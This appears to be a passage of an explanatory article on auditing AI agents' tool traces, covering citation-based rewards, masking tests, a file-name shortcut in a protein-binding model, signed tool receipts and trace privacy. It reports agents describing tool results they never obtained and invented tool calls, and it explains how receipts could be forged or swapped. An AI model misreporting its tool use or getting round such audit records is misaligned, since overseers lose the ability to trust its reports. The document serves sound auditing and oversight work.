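$$R = A \times T \times \left(w_0 + w_1 \, \frac{\text{tool calls cited}}{\text{tool calls made}}\right).$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $T$ is 1 only if every record passes every check, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are fixed weights. A single invented source therefore reduces the reward to zero, even if the answer is right. The last term rewards the model for avoiding calls that it never cites.

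The same model scored 70.9% after training on tool use alone, 73.6% when the training examples included source records, and 78.2% after reinforcement learning. Its tool calls on the 2,550 test questions fell from 4,949 to 3,486. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% with the same tools, but that comparison is less informative because Yu and colleagues trained their own model on more than 10,000 examples from the same dataset.

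The records are still the model's own statements. In one example, the model had to find out when a motorcycle maker shown in a picture first entered racing. It ran text recognition on the picture but never cited the result, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the call was redundant. A missing citation doesn't prove that, since a model can be influenced by text it doesn't cite. Better evidence that the call was redundant is that the final version of the model skipped it and still got the answer right. Yu and colleagues point out that their checks can't prove that a model used the evidence it cites.

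### Removing, replacing and masking evidence

Yu and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the cited evidence when they prepared their training data. They removed or masked each piece of cited evidence and discarded the example if the answer and its source records stayed the same. After this and other filters, 14,183 of 23,655 examples remained.

For Tarn Valley, an auditor could remove the revenue line, replace 230 with 260, or mask both figures with a placeholder. Each has a weakness:

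- Removal can miss real dependence if the same figures appear elsewhere. When the main accounts and the five-year summary both show 200 and 230, deleting either one leaves the answer at 15%. The auditor has to delete both.
- Replacement gives the clearest result if the answer moves to 30%, but the new figure has to fit the rest of the report. If the divisions still add up to 230, the model may notice the discrepancy and ignore the new total.
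- Masking keeps the layout of the table, but a placeholder is unusual text, and the model may decline to answer because of it.

The auditor should run both versions several times. If the model answers 15% in nine of ten runs with the original report and in eight of ten with the figures masked, there is no clear evidence that the answer depends on the figures. Masking something irrelevant, such as the chairman's name, also helps show whether any change to the text affects the answer.

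Tests like these need the original tool results, and an auditor can sometimes confirm that the saved copies are accurate. Gurram, whose substitution test changed a tool's input, also reran the logged tool calls. Because the tools were simulated, all 10,396 results checked matched the logged ones, except for the dates in weather forecasts.

Recomputing the results also exposed mistakes by human annotators. Gurram's automatic check disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 18 traces. The recomputed results supported the check in 16 of these and were ambiguous in the other two. The annotators had worked from task descriptions and had not seen what the tools should have returned. In eight of the 18 traces, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

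### A shortcut in a file name

A trace can be full of relevant evidence that the model doesn't rely on. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found an example in biology. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether an immune-cell receptor would bind to a peptide, a short piece of protein. The model received results from five analysis tools on properties such as protein stability and contact area.

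The tools appeared to help a great deal. Liu and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen binding pair above a non-binding one, so guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.81 with the tool results, and a comparison model without them scored 0.49.

To look for shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, with no biological knowledge, on each tool's output. It still scored 0.64 on the third tool's output because a file name there contained the protein structure's database identifier. Certain identifiers happened to be more common among binding pairs, and a lookup table based on their first two digits scored 0.70. When the classifier received the output of all five tools together, it scored no better than guessing because the other text obscured the clue. Auditors should therefore examine each tool's output separately.

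Liu and colleagues then masked every identifier and ran the trained model again, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.50. When they masked the peptide sequences instead, the score was 0.82, which is suspicious because the peptide is part of what the receptor is supposed to bind to.

This is strong evidence about one model on one benchmark with one set of tools. Masking may also have removed other useful information or made the input unfamiliar, and the test measures only the model's behavior, not what happened inside it. The model had learned the shortcut from thousands of labeled examples, so the result doesn't imply that a general chatbot would use file names as clues. But checking that the tools ran and returned accurate results could not have revealed the problem.

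### Signed receipts

An audit also assumes that nobody has altered the trace. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from tamper-evident records, in which later changes can be detected, and attested records, which carry proof that an outsider can check. None of the systems they compared was reported to use more than ordinary logging. Ordinary logging is fine for a developer fixing a bug, but less suitable for an outside auditor, who has to trust a log that the developer could have edited.

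*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools issues a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters even one character of that data. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that didn't happen.

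The model labels each claim in its answer with a receipt number, and the software checks each claim against its receipt. If the model writes that it found five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch than planted ones.

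Basu writes that a receipt's signature protects the number of results, but the published formula leaves that field out. Someone could therefore change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature, and an auditor would have to recount the results in the saved output to notice. Basu's signatures also use the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses a pair of keys, so outsiders can check a signature but can't create one. Its receipts also distinguish calls that the software rejected before running them from calls that ran and failed.

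Separate records can all be genuine and still not belong together. For example, someone could attach a log from March to an answer from June that cites a corrected version of the annual report. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects such mismatches by computing one fingerprint from the claim, the cited passage, the version of the source and the steps of the run. It caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap parts between records. When the attacker moved a claim from one record to another, a citation stored alongside a separate log exposed only 18% of the swaps, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%.

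Hu and colleagues also show that such records can't guarantee that a source supports a claim. Their system rejected all 144 receipts with altered contents, but its basic test for support only checks whether at least half the words in a claim appear in the passage. It therefore accepted all 16 unsupported claims that met this threshold. "Revenue fell by 15%" could pass the test even if the passage reports a rise of 15%. A stricter test that also looked for conflicting numbers and names did much better, but still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger trial.

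A signature therefore shows only that a record hasn't changed since the software signed it. The page may still be inaccurate or fail to support the claim, and the answer may not have depended on it. A receipt for the October story would pass every check even if the model reported 18% as growth for the full year. The signature also can't show that the software recorded the run accurately. Hu and colleagues assume that it did, but an operator who controls both the software and the key could sign a false record.

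### Auditing one answer

Suppose a financial app answers, "Tarn Valley's revenue grew by 18% in 2025", and cites page 41 of the annual report. An auditor could work through it in this order:

1. Save anything that might disappear, including the answer, the trace, the retrieved text, the exact version of the report, and the model's name and settings.
2. Write down the claim precisely. Here it is that the whole company's revenue was 18% higher in 2025 than in 2024.
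3. Check that the tools ran and returned complete results. The log shows a file search and a web search, neither with an error. If there are signed receipts, compare them with the saved text.
4. Read the cited page. Page 41 shows total revenue of $200 million and $230 million, so it doesn't support 18%.
5. Redo the calculation. It gives 15%, so the answer is wrong. Someone who only needed the right figure can stop here.
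6. Look for the wrong number in the rest of the retrieved text. It appears in the headline of the October story.
7. Test whether the answer depended on the headline. Change 18% to 11% throughout the saved copy of the story and run the model ten times, then run it ten times with the original text. If most answers change from 18% to 11%, the model was taking the figure from the story.
8. Record each finding separately: the tools worked, the citation failed, the answer was wrong, and it depended on a story about a single quarter.

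The last two steps show the developer what to fix. An instruction to take annual figures only from annual reports might have helped, but better arithmetic wouldn't have.

If the answer had been 15%, the auditor would follow the same order but change the revenue line in step 7. Steps 6 and 7 require a readable copy of the retrieved text, which some search tools don't provide.

### Storage, privacy and retention

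Text traces take up little storage. A trace of 20,000 tokens is roughly 80 kilobytes, so a million of them take up about 80 gigabytes. Uploaded files and images need more space. In Hu and colleagues' tests, verifying a receipt (a saved record) took about a millisecond, while running the task again took 17 seconds. The larger demands are repeated model runs and the time a person needs to read the sources.

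Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful traces contain the most sensitive material. Wang and colleagues list personal data, confidential documents, passwords and the contents of a model's long-term memory. Suppose a Tarn Valley accountant uploads the draft annual report in February, a month before publication. Anyone with access to the logs can then read figures that could move the company's share price. An outside auditor would also need access, and a test that runs the model again may send the draft to the AI provider a second time.

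Developers can limit who reads the traces, encrypt them and remove details that an audit is unlikely to need. But removing details can also remove evidence. If a privacy filter replaces every amount of money with "[REDACTED]", nobody can check whether the model read 230 or 150.

A developer could keep only the hashes and delete the text. An auditor can later confirm that a draft the accountant still has is the file the model received, but no one can recover the text from the hash if every copy is gone. Hashes also hide short or predictable values poorly, because someone could hash every likely salary until one matched.

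Retention rules limit how late an audit can happen. If a company deletes its traces after 90 days, a customer who disputes an answer after six months can still check it against the annual report, but nobody can establish what the model read. Keeping everything indefinitely would solve this, but would also leave years of confidential files for someone to steal. A developer could keep full traces for a short time and save them for longer when an answer leads to a complaint or an important decision, but this only works if someone flags the answer before its trace is deleted.
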